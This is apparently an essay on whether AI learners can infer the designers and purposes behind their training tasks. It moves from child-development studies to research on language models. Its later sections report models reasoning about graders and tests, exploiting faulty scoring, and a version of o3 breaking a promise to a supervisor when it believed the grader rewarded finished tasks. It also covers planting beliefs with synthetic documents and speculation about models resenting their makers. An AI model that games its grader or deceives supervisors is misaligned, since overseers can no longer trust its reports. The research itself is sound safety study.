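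The older index of James and colleagues combines both groups into one number, from 0 when everybody guesses right to 1 when everybody answers "don't know". Random guessing with no "don't know" answers gives 0.5. The result in the table gives 0.63, and most of the excess over 0.5 comes from the 60 agents for which the probe gave no answer. Counting "don't know" as evidence of blinding makes sense for patients, who usually have no reason to hide what they think. With a probe, the firm could raise the score by raising the confidence required for a guess, so Bang's index is the safer choice.

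With more than two purposes, chance is no longer one half. If a probe must always choose among eight equally common purposes, the firm can use

(share of right guesses − 1/8) / (1 − 1/8),

which is again 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. A probe that is right for 23 agents out of 100 scores 0.12. That looks small, but it is about three standard errors above chance. Even then, a good score shows only that the agents differ according to the purpose behind their streams.

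## Judging whether a regularity points to a purpose

Compressors, predictors and classifiers can find a pattern in a task stream, but a learner needs two more inferences to get from the pattern to a purpose. It has to infer a rule from the pattern, such as "every grid is an odd number of squares wide", and then infer that someone with aims chose the rule. Many rules hold without anyone intending them. For example, salt crystals grow as cubes, and most coasts have two high tides a day.

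Arguments for God's existence from order in nature also have to get from a regularity to a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* separates the premise that the world has a certain feature from the premise that this feature is good evidence of design. Training mostly rewards a learning system only for finding a rule. Most of the evidence on how anyone infers aims from a rule comes from experiments with children.

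### Toys from a box

In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed that preschoolers infer a preference when someone's choices don't match the mix of toys on offer. According to Education Week (2010), 72 preschoolers watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, from a box. The box held only red discs for a third of the children, 50 per cent red discs for another third, and 18 per cent for the rest. The children then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked from three options, and repeated the task with other toys.

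*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports that, out of two chances, the children picked Squirrel's toy 0.96 times on average with the uniform box, 1.29 times with the half-and-half box and 1.67 times with the 18 per cent box. The score for the uniform box did not differ significantly from the 0.67 expected from guessing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a similar experiment with children of 18 to 24 months. They inferred a preference when an adult took five toys of a kind that made up 18 per cent of the box, but not when that kind made up 82 per cent.

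Lucas and colleagues explain such results with a model from economics. A chooser who gives option i the value uᵢ picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),

and the child works backwards from the choices to the values by Bayes's rule. Suppose Squirrel is 20 times as likely to take any one red disc as any one flower. If the box stays much the same as he takes toys out, he picks five red discs from the 18 per cent box 36 per cent of the time. A squirrel with no preference would do so about once in 5,300 times, so the five discs favour a preference by about 1,900 to 1. With the half-and-half box, they favour it by only 25 to 1. With the uniform box they say nothing, because any squirrel would have taken red discs.

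The children could see what was in the box, but a maze agent sees only the mazes it is given. If every maze has aisles, the agent can't tell whether the firm chose them over many other kinds of maze or the program can make no other kind. A drawback of the two-stage plan is that it gives the agent something like a view of the box. The firm trains on a borrowed generator first and adds its warehouse layouts at the end, so the early mazes show what else was possible.

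The model also suggests why a learner might learn a rule without inferring a purpose behind it. In an older experiment that Lucas and colleagues discuss, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked a child for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5 per cent of offers from 14-month-olds and 69 per cent of offers from 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues propose that the younger children had seen too little evidence to give up a simpler theory, such as that everyone likes the same things or that some foods are just good. A maze agent could similarly treat aisles as just a feature of mazes.

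### Characters in blindfolds

*Who Peeked?* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 444 children aged four to seven heard stories that closely parallel designer blinding. In each story, a blindfolded character took ten gumballs from a bowl of yummy red ones and yucky purple ones, and the child judged whether the character had peeked. The children knew what the characters wanted, so they had to decide only whether knowledge had guided the choice.

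In one experiment with 123 children, the bowl held 10 red gumballs and 40 purple ones. Characters drew two, five or eight red gumballs, either mixed in with the purple or with all of one colour before the other. A blind draw would produce at least five red gumballs about once in 55 tries, and at least eight about once in 289,000. From shortly before age five, children mostly said that the characters who drew eight red gumballs had peeked and that those who drew two had not, whatever the order. Order mattered only for the characters who drew five. From about age five and a half, children mostly said that these characters had not peeked if the colours were mixed, but remained undecided if the colours came out separately. This effect was weak, and Chung and colleagues could not clearly separate the responses to the two orders at any single age.

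A direct comparison gave a clearer result. Two characters each took five red and five purple gumballs from half-and-half bowls, one in mixed order and the other in two runs, taking all of one colour before the other. When the researchers asked which character had peeked, most of the five- to seven-year-olds chose the one with the runs (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 80 per cent). Only 2 of the 252 possible orders consist of two unbroken runs. The runs brought the character no extra red gumballs, so these children saw deliberate control in a pattern that served no obvious aim. A learner with the same habit might conclude that somebody had sorted its mazes, but not know why.

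In the last experiment, characters took eight yummy gumballs from a bowl that held either mostly yummy or mostly yucky ones. Children suspected peeking more often when the bowl was mostly yucky, so they weren't simply accusing anyone who did well. As the paper describes it, the mostly yucky bowl held only five yummy gumballs, so taking eight was impossible even with peeking. The children were probably judging by rough proportions.

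Chung and colleagues warn that their questions suggested cheating to the children, so the results don't show when children would suspect it unprompted. This matters for a maze agent because nobody asks it whether the staff have peeked.

### Regular sequences and partial replies

Babies seem to connect regular sequences with people. Bower, reporting from a conference for Science News, describes experiments by Lili Ma in which infants of nine to ten months first saw a mechanical claw and a human hand each pick up and drop coloured balls. Nine balls then rolled down a chute, sometimes in a regular pattern such as three yellow, three red, three yellow, and sometimes at random. The researchers then removed a barrier to reveal what had apparently released the balls. After a regular pattern, infants looked much longer at the claw than at the hand, as if the claw surprised them. After a random pattern,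 they looked only slightly longer at the hand, too little to suggest any firm expectation. Bower gives no sample size for the work, which Ma and Xu published in 2013.

The infants' expectation is wrong for task streams. A short loop in a program can repeat three yellow, three red indefinitely, while people who arrange things by hand get bored and make mistakes. A perfectly regular stream of mazes is therefore better evidence of a machine than of a person arranging them by hand, although a person may have programmed the machine.

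Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, studied something closer to an adaptive curriculum. Infants watched two drop-shaped figures take turns to make three sounds. The reply always repeated all three sounds in one version, half of them on average in another (A–B–C might be answered with A–D–E), and none in the third. One of the figures then turned towards one of two objects. Infants tend to look at the object a figure turns towards if they take the figure for an agent.

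Only the infants who had seen partial repetition looked reliably longer at the object the figure had turned to. Tauzin and Gergely conclude that infants see agents where replies depend on each other but are not fully predictable, because neither echoing nor random noise would let two parties achieve anything together. Each group had 48 infants, and the effect was medium-sized. Two of the three groups came from an earlier study, so the infants were not randomly assigned across all three. The "random" version also followed a rule, because it never repeated a sound, whereas a truly random sequence sometimes would.

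Infants respond to such exchanges whether they take part or only watch. Beier and Carey (2013) describe earlier studies in which infants watched an unfamiliar object beep in response to an experimenter's speech. The infants afterwards followed the object's "gaze" and treated its movements as goal-directed.

By this standard, a fixed random stream looks like noise, because the next maze doesn't depend on what the agent did. A curriculum that always makes the next maze easier after a failure and harder after a success looks like an echo. An adaptive curriculum with some randomness falls between them, and an infant might take it for an agent, although a few lines of code can produce it. If the curriculum follows the easier-or-harder rule 80 per cent of the time, and successes and failures are equally common, each result gives the agent about 0.28 bits of information about the next maze, compared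 with 1 bit for the strict rule and none for the random stream.

Results with infants need some caution. In Placi et al. (2020), infants failed a control condition in which the result was certain, which made their performance on the probability task hard to interpret. People also see agents for reasons unrelated to regularity. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent after it had blocked somebody's goal, but not after it had helped or opened and closed a box. If adult auditors share this bias, they may be too quick to see intentions in a batch of mazes that their learning agent keeps failing.

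### Sober's objection

None of these participants had to come up with the idea of a chooser. The preschoolers already knew that a puppet might like one toy better than another, and the infants had watched hands for months. A network trained only on mazes has no such background, and an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober seems to imply that it therefore couldn't judge whether a regularity points to a purpose.

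Sober argues against the claim that living things are too improbable to have arisen without a designer. He replies that a low probability under one hypothesis proves nothing by itself. It must be compared with the probability of the same features if a designer had made them, which depends on what the designer wanted and could do. He doesn't ask for proof of the designer's exact goals, but the comparison requires some assumption about them. A typical random 10-by-10 maze with walls on a third of its squares has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10²⁷. This doesn't suggest that anyone designed it, since every other maze of the kind is about as improbable.

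A case from New Jersey shows how much the assumptions matter. Nicholas Caputo, a county clerk and a Democrat, was supposed to draw the order of parties on the ballot at random, and the Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. If the draws were fair, a result at least that favourable to them would occur about once in 52 billion sets of 41. Bias is a convincing explanation because people know Caputo was a Democrat and believe that being listed first helps a party. A visitor who knew neither of these things could recognise the sequence only as unusually regular. In fair draws, it is as improbable as any other specific sequence, at 1 in 2.2 trillion.

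### Averaging over simple aims

A learner without any knowledge of designers could reply by averaging. It would list possible aims g, give each a weight w(g) that is larger for simpler aims, and calculate

P(T|designer) = Σ_g w(g) P(T|g).

The probability that Sober found missing now has a value, given by the same kind of mixture that the ideal predictor used for the generator's settings.

Suppose all 65,536 configurations of the maze firm's settings are equally likely without a designer, and a designer who wants warehouse robots would choose the firm's configuration one time in 16. If a learner that knows about firms gives that aim a weight of 1/4, the configuration has a probability of about 1/64 under the designer hypothesis, compared with 1/65,536 without a designer. The configuration therefore favours a designer by about 1,000 to 1.

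A learner with no information about firms might weight 1,024 possible aims equally. If the other 1,023 have no bearing on the settings, the warehouse aim contributes 1/1,024 × 1/16, or 4/65,536, and the others together contribute roughly another 1/65,536. The evidence for a designer is then only 5 to 1. If the generator is fixed, more mazes won't raise that ratio, because the designer chose only the settings.

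So the learner can still judge whether a regularity points to a purpose, but Sober was right that the judgment depends mostly on assumptions about the designer. In this example, not knowing what firms want weakens the evidence 200-fold, which is a good argument for keeping facts about people out of early training. Evidence of a purpose can also be strong when training gives the learner little incentive to look for one. A factor of 1,000 is only 10 bits, far too little for training to reward noticeably, but a system that considered the question for some other reason could end up fairly sure of the answer.

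An aim becomes worth considering when several features serve it. A single setting with four options can provide at most 2 bits of evidence, and picking one aim out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so any one aim would still be unlikely. But a single aim can explain long aisles, room to turn and exits along one wall, which would be separate coincidences without a designer.

### Two formal tests for agents

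In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of averaging into a test for agents. They described a device directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by the function it tries to optimise. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent or a device from its behaviour alone. Their examples were objects moving around a small grid. If an object crosses an empty room in a straight line, "it moves right" describes it as well as "it wants to reach the far wall". If it reaches the same square from many starting points, around walls that keep changing, naming that square as its goal gives a much shorter description than listing its moves.

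The verdict depends on which devices and goals the observer counts as simple, so observers with different assumptions may disagree. The paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, reflects this. The test therefore addresses Sober's objection by making the assumptions explicit.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal test, on which agents are roughly systems that would have acted differently if their actions had affected the world in a different way. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its makers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one.

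The same holds for the firm's generator. If training on mazes with aisles made robots worse in warehouses, the program would still produce those mazes, but the firm would have chosen other settings had it known. The firm's aims shaped the mazes only through how it built the generator, which it finished before the agent saw its first maze. The table applies both tests to four sources of mazes.

| What picks the mazes | Does an aim predict them better than a plain rule? | Would the picks change if mazes affected the learner differently? |
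|---|---|---|
| Fixed random generator | Only through its settings | No |
| Program that favours levels the learner solves half the time | Hardly, because the rule is as short as the aim | No, it applies the same formula |
| Program trained to find levels with high regret | Possibly | Yes, after further training |
| Employee who wants a good warehouse robot | Probably | Yes, once the employee notices |

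An adaptive curriculum can therefore respond to the learner at every step and still fail both tests for an agent. Even a curriculum that passes them may aim only to improve the learner, and almost any designer would share that aim.

An agent inside the stream would have trouble applying Kenton's test. It can't alter a fixed generator's output, so it has nothing to experiment on. With an adaptive curriculum, it could fail on purpose and see whether the mazes get easier. Easier mazes would show that something tracks its results, but a simple formula would react the same way. To tell a formula from a teacher with aims, the agent would have to change how practice affects it while keeping its scores the same, which seems far beyond a maze agent. Failing on purpose also loses points, so training discourages the experiment.

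### Learning the statistics without the concepts

People who design tasks also leave their concepts in them, such as symmetry or "a row with a gap". A learner can do well on such tasks without picking up those concepts. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) compared human-made tasks with machine-made imitations. Each task was a 4-by-4 board of red and white tiles. To make the human boards, the researchers covered one tile and asked a person what colour it should be if a very simple rule had generated the board. They then passed the result to the next person, who did the same for another tile. After many rounds, the boards reflected what people expect simple patterns to look like.

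To make the imitations, Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to predict a covered tile from the other 15, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then used it to fill in boards by the same procedure, starting from random tiles. The two sets had similar statistics. The human boards averaged 8.4 red tiles and the machine boards 7.4, a difference that was not significant.

A meta-learner then trained on human-made boards for a million episodes. It saw one red tile and had to uncover the rest while turning over as few white tiles as possible. On new boards, it did significantly better on the machine-made imitations than on the human-made boards, although it had never trained on any imitations. People did better on the human-made boards. The meta-learner had evidently learned a lot from the human-made boards, but what it learned was more useful on the imitations.

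So a system can learn the statistics of a designer's tasks without acquiring the designer's concepts. The firm's agent might learn exactly how often aisles occur and how long they are, without grouping its mazes in a way that a person would call "like a warehouse". That would make it harder for the agent to infer the purpose from the rule. The evidence for this is indirect, because Kumar and colleagues inferred the difference in concepts from scores, and boards made by one network may simply be easier for another. The human boards also had no purpose beyond looking simple. Even if the agent stores the information in an unfamiliar form, it remains in the stream, so a later system that has the concepts might recover the purpose from it.

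Kumar and colleagues easily added the concepts by having people describe the boards in words and training the meta-learner to predict a numerical representation of those descriptions alongside its main task. It then behaved more like people, doing better on the human boards and worse on the machine-made ones. Short computer programs that drew the boards had a similar effect if they could reuse pieces learned from earlier programs. Descriptions that only listed the position of every red tile made the meta-learner behave less like people than people's own descriptions did. A firm that wants its agent to learn little about its makers should therefore be wary of adding employees' descriptions of the mazes to the training, even if those descriptions never mention a parcel.

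## Applying the method to language models trained on human text

Suppose the parcel firm starts with a large language model instead of a new network, and describes its mazes to the model in words. Before it sees the first maze, the model has already read about software companies, benchmark tests, exam marking and warehouse robots. Randomizing the mazes can't remove this knowledge, so the firm can't hide that somebody set the tasks, though it can still hide which of the many designers the model has read about set them.

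Training on human text also removes some of the protection that ignorance gives. A language model already contains information about parcel firms and what they tend to want before it is given the first maze, so the same settings give it much stronger evidence of a designer than they give a new network. But the limit on the leak still holds, because it doesn't depend on what text the learner was trained on.

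### Reasoning about graders during training

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can see when they start to think about who is scoring them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through a part of its training that used reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to make it more capable, before any safety training.

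They gave capability tests and alignment tests to versions of the model from different points in this training. The capability tests were hard engineering tasks, and the alignment tests were situations in which the model could gain by misbehaving, such as an impossible programming job that it could falsely report as finished. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the training, although the training had included no situations of this kind. The share stayed at zero on the capability tests.

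Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured metagaming, their term for a broader habit of reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the situation as described. For example, the model might reason about whether hidden tests will run on its code, or how an automatic grader works. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

Longer transcripts don't explain the increase in reasoning about graders. In a test about falsifying a log, the share of transcripts with such reasoning rose steadily while their length stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more than length. In a question-answering test, the model's reasoning about being tested increased over training when the researchers told it that a score above some threshold would block its release, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would.

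Reasoning can count as metagaming even when it is wrong. A model may correctly infer that it is in an alignment test but wrongly infer that the test rewards obeying every instruction. The rise therefore shows that the model reasoned about scoring more often, but not that it got better at working out what earned points.

The model also seemed poor at naming its testers. Across five alignment tests, it used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is a separate AI safety organisation, but the model applied the name to almost anything concerning tests, deception or alignment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in a test but attributed the test to the wrong organisation. These mistakes are mildly encouraging for someone who wants to hide a particular designer from a model that already knows about designers in general. But these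 models had no particular reason to identify the tester, whereas the coding agent that AISI told to find out what it could did identify its tester.

Later training, including safety training, changed metagaming unevenly. Between the late training version and the released o3, the share of transcripts with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in the log test, barely changed in the impossible programming job (62.1 to 58.3 per cent), and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent in the question-answering test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model in the log test had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

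Other models show a related change in behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of openly available models, with one model in each pair from before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and one from after. It uses eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers did not intend. In one, a file that should have described a task was empty, and the scoring checked only the format of the answer, so an invented answer scored well.

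After the training, models exploited such opportunities 32 to 170 per cent more often, depending on the pair. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The trained models also wrote more about how they would be scored, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models thought about scoring more or only expressed those thoughts more. Greater ability explains some of the increase in exploitation, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to exploit it.

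### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A toy task illustrates the change in o3. The prompt asks for an odd number, but metadata beside it indicates that the grader rewards even ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reproduces one transcript in which a version of o3 from late in training knowingly ignored the request and gave an even number.

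In variations on this task, the late version followed the hint more often than either an early version or the released o3. Renaming the field that held the hint made little difference. The late version still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers added that they didn't want this. But the wording of the instructions had a large effect. A prompt this bare gives a model little basis for judging what the prompt's author wants, so the task mostly measures which interpretation the model leans towards.

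Højmark and colleagues designed a stronger test. A model that pursues high scores and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, describing an invented world in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one code style and another party preferred the opposite (single versus double quotation marks, for example). A second set of documents reversed the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote.

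Call the style f, the grader G and the other party D, and let R be the share of programs in which a copy uses the style. The measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted both rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a style a model already uses 95 per cent of the time can't become much more common.

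The second party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may generalize them to everyone else. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same part of its training and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The model's preference for the grader grew over training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. When the documents set two of these alternatives against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

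They then ran a test with honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when the preferences were reversed. The figures for the early version were 40 and 24 per cent. A single choice by the late version gives about 0.50 bits of information on which set of documents it had read, compared with 0.02 for the early version.

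This is a single training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. In complicated tasks, models sometimes failed to recall the documents, so a result of zero would be hard to interpret. The main finding still seems fairly secure, because it rests on differences between versions that went through the same procedure. It suggests that the scoring rule deserves at least as much attention as the content of the tasks when training a language model by reinforcement learning.

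The researchers also had to hide their own purpose. When a prompt stated the grader's preference, models sometimes recognised it as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. Training the beliefs into the model avoided this cue. A search of the transcripts found no clear case of a model suspecting that its new beliefs were planted, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

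Searching transcripts can miss suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and so underestimate how often it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding from training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

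### Disagreement over the transcripts

A critic of the work on metagaming argued that the concept depends on what whoever wrote the prompt regards as part of the situation, which the model can't know. Some people who set a task want the model to consider how they will judge the result, and others don't. A model that tries to work out which kind of person wrote the prompt is already thinking about something outside the task, so it could count as metagaming whatever it concludes.

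The critic's main example was a transcript in which o3 was given a benchmark question and asked whether that text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. The model tried to identify the question's dataset from memory. That seems sensible, and it is hard to say what it should have done instead.

One of the authors replied that the criticism treats the most confusing transcript as typical. The authors had included it to show that the reasoning doesn't divide neatly into aligned and misaligned. In clearer cases, a model given an ordinary task reasons about monitoring even though nothing in the task mentions it. The author agreed that the field needs better definitions. The author also noted that the original work describes metagaming as harmless in itself and found no sign that the model had taken on a malicious character, and pointed to the experiment with altered beliefs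 as more rigorous evidence.

The critic already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but disagreed with the author about how widely this happens. The critic had hardly ever seen the same models cheat in everyday programming, and proposed that they chase scores mainly when a task looks like it will be scored. The author thinks that cheating in everyday programming is fairly common.

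The criticism seems right about individual transcripts. The paper had itself warned that a transcript often fits several incompatible explanations of why the model acted as it did. But ambiguous prompts don't explain why later versions responded differently to the same prompts.

If the critic is right about tasks that look scored, the parcel firm's points table and step limit could be enough to make a language model look for a grader, whatever the mazes contain. The firm could check this by presenting the same mazes as ordinary requests from a colleague, with no visible score, and comparing the model's reasoning. But it would still have to score the answers during training, so the model might learn to treat ordinary requests as scored too.

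### Taking the subject out of the training text

If a language model learns the idea of a designer from its training text, a firm could try changing that text. *Procedural Pretraining* and related experiments trained models on artificial sequences first, but the models still needed large amounts of human text afterwards. Other researchers have removed one subject from the training text, or used only text from before a certain date.

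*Alignment Pretraining* provides the most relevant figures. Its filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the text in the main phase of training, including general writing about AI and stories about hostile machines. In the tests, models chose between a good and a bad action in a difficult situation. Filtering reduced the share of bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent on questions drawn from articles, and from 40 to 22 per cent on questions drawn from textbooks.

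Adding the synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, without the filter, cut bad choices on the article questions to 9 per cent. Using the filter as well gave about the same result, so hiding the subject added little to behaviour on these tests once the model had good examples to follow. The advantage of the stories remained after later training for helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

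Filtering training text can have lasting effects on what a model can do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models trained on text with material on biological threats filtered out resisted attempts to restore that knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. But the idea of a designer is much easier to restore. A single sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" may be enough, and most prompts for a working system contain something like it.

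Training a model only on old text is a more thorough way to keep modern knowledge from it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Its makers converted scanned pages into text with older software, because newer AI-based programs can insert modern facts into the pages they read. Modern knowledge can therefore leak in through the conversion software even when every document is old. Telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff is no substitute, because later knowledge can still influence its answers.

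*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several such models, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Their loss per byte was 19 to 42 per cent higher on the later text. The models' ignorance of later events could explain this gap, but the gap is a poor measure of that ignorance. Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, also did 42 per cent worse on text from after its cutoff, so some of the difference probably comes from the kinds of text in the test.

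The training text for these models presumably contains nothing about reinforcement learning or AI companies, but it probably describes school examiners, employers, inventors and a God who designed the world. *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, so even the model with the 1875 cutoff may have been trained on a story about a creature that turns on its maker. Training on old text could hide the modern details of who trains AI systems and why, but it would not hide the idea that someone with aims sets tasks. It would also leave the firm with a model whose training text never mentions forklift trucks or barcodes.

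### Telling the model what its training is for

A designer can also do the opposite and explain part of the training to the model. Researchers use inoculation prompting, for example, when training data contain behaviour they don't want, such as flattery or cheating on tests. During training, they add an instruction that asks for this behaviour. When they later remove the instruction, the model shows less of the behaviour than if it had trained on the same data without the instruction. This is likely because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training has less effect on how the model acts in general.

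Two papers from October 2025 share the name *Inoculation Prompting*. The one subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment" suggests choosing instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour strongly in the original model. In most of its experiments, these instructions also worked best in training. But three instructions that produced a lot of flattery gave little protection against it, and choosing instructions this way failed for a model that had never learned to follow instructions.

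The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", shows how much the model's existing beliefs matter. After the researchers taught a model that somebody called Bob speaks Spanish, the words "You are Bob" could inoculate it against Spanish, although they don't mention the language. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code tended to misbehave in unrelated ways. An instruction mentioning "malice" prevented nearly all of this, while one mentioning being "evil" worked somewhat less well.

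Still, simply telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could revive the wider misbehaviour, which surprised the researchers. Højmark and colleagues also describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy, citing *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, as evidence that undesirable behaviour can still spread. Explaining the role of a behaviour may therefore limit where it appears without removing it from the model.

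More generally, training can reward a model for thinking about its grader when the scoring rewards something other than what the prompt requests. Suppose that 3 per cent of a million programming tasks have a faulty check that accepts only a wrong answer. A model that follows the instructions will fail those 30,000 tasks, but a model that works out what the checks accept can pass them. That advantage would disappear if the prompts said what the checks accept. A designer can reduce the mismatch by changing the request, as inoculation prompting does, or by repairing the checks. Repair is better where possible, but both methods require the designer to know about the fault.

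### Synthetic documents that a model may recognise

Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text also gives a model evidence about its designers, because somebody had to produce the stories. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a sufficiently capable model could notice this, since the synthetic documents refer to events that no other text mentions and language models are good at recognising where a text came from. The model might conclude that its makers distrusted it and tried to give it a false picture of the world. It might then identify with a familiar character, the child who discovers that its parents have lied, and come to resent its makers.

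The essay presents this as speculation, and one respondent pointed out that it has no empirical support. The respondent also thought that a neutral model would be more likely to resent its later training than a model with a good start would be to resent the earlier training that provided it. The respondent's main objection was that developers have no reason to deceive the model, since they could say openly that the stories are artificial and explain their purpose, probably without making them less effective.

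The two sides disagreed about how much a document's source affects what a model learns from it. The essay cites work in which models learned to treat documents differently according to their quality. The reply cites 2025 research by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of the source made little difference. The essay's author answered that the same research had found planted beliefs to be fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. *Alignment Pretraining* generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 550 times the 20 million in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

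Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise as the essay describes. The commenter argued that the model would have to understand its situation while reading the stories, or remember them in detail once it understood. By then it would have read synthetic text written for many other purposes and would have no fixed idea of what natural training data look like. The author replied that a model may still distinguish exercises meant to teach a skill from documents that claim to describe the world.

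That distinction seems important for a task stream, because disguising a purpose carries a risk that leaving it unstated does not. A model that recognises an artificial maze as artificial has not discovered a lie, since nobody presented the maze as real. If the firm presented the same maze as the floor plan of a real hospital to disguise its interest in parcels, a model that saw through the story would learn that somebody wanted to mislead it, which might be more revealing than the aisles.

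### What to hide and what to disclose

Some researchers see little point in trying to reduce a model's situational awareness, its knowledge of what it is and what is happening around it. Recent models already have a lot of it, and users keep adding to it because a model works better when it knows more about the job. On this view, hiding information remains practical mainly in tests and in a few real uses that require it, such as blind review.

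This is probably right about the existence of designers, but it doesn't follow that disclosure will solve the problem. The late version of o3 had read documents saying that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, yet it still broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded something else. The stories in *Alignment Pretraining* worked differently, because they showed AI systems acting well and gave reasons for their choices. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately kept such examples out of their documents so that a model could not just imitate them. The models were also trained differently, so the two results don't show which kind of disclosure would work better on the same model.

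Telling a model how it will be tested can also spoil the test. If the firm tells the model it will be judged on how carefully it moves around glassware, careful movement in that test won't show how the model behaves elsewhere. Keeping the criterion secret helps only if the model can't guess it, and a language model that has read about warehouses may guess that breakages matter.

The parcel firm could reasonably tell the model that it is in training, that the mazes are artificial and how it earns points, while withholding the layouts planned for the final test. It would mix those layouts with ordinary work so that nothing marks them as special. Students who know that an exam is coming still have to learn the whole subject if they don't know the questions. The firm would also need to draw the test layouts at random from everything the robot might meet, since a model that noticed the same few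 situations in every test could prepare for only those.
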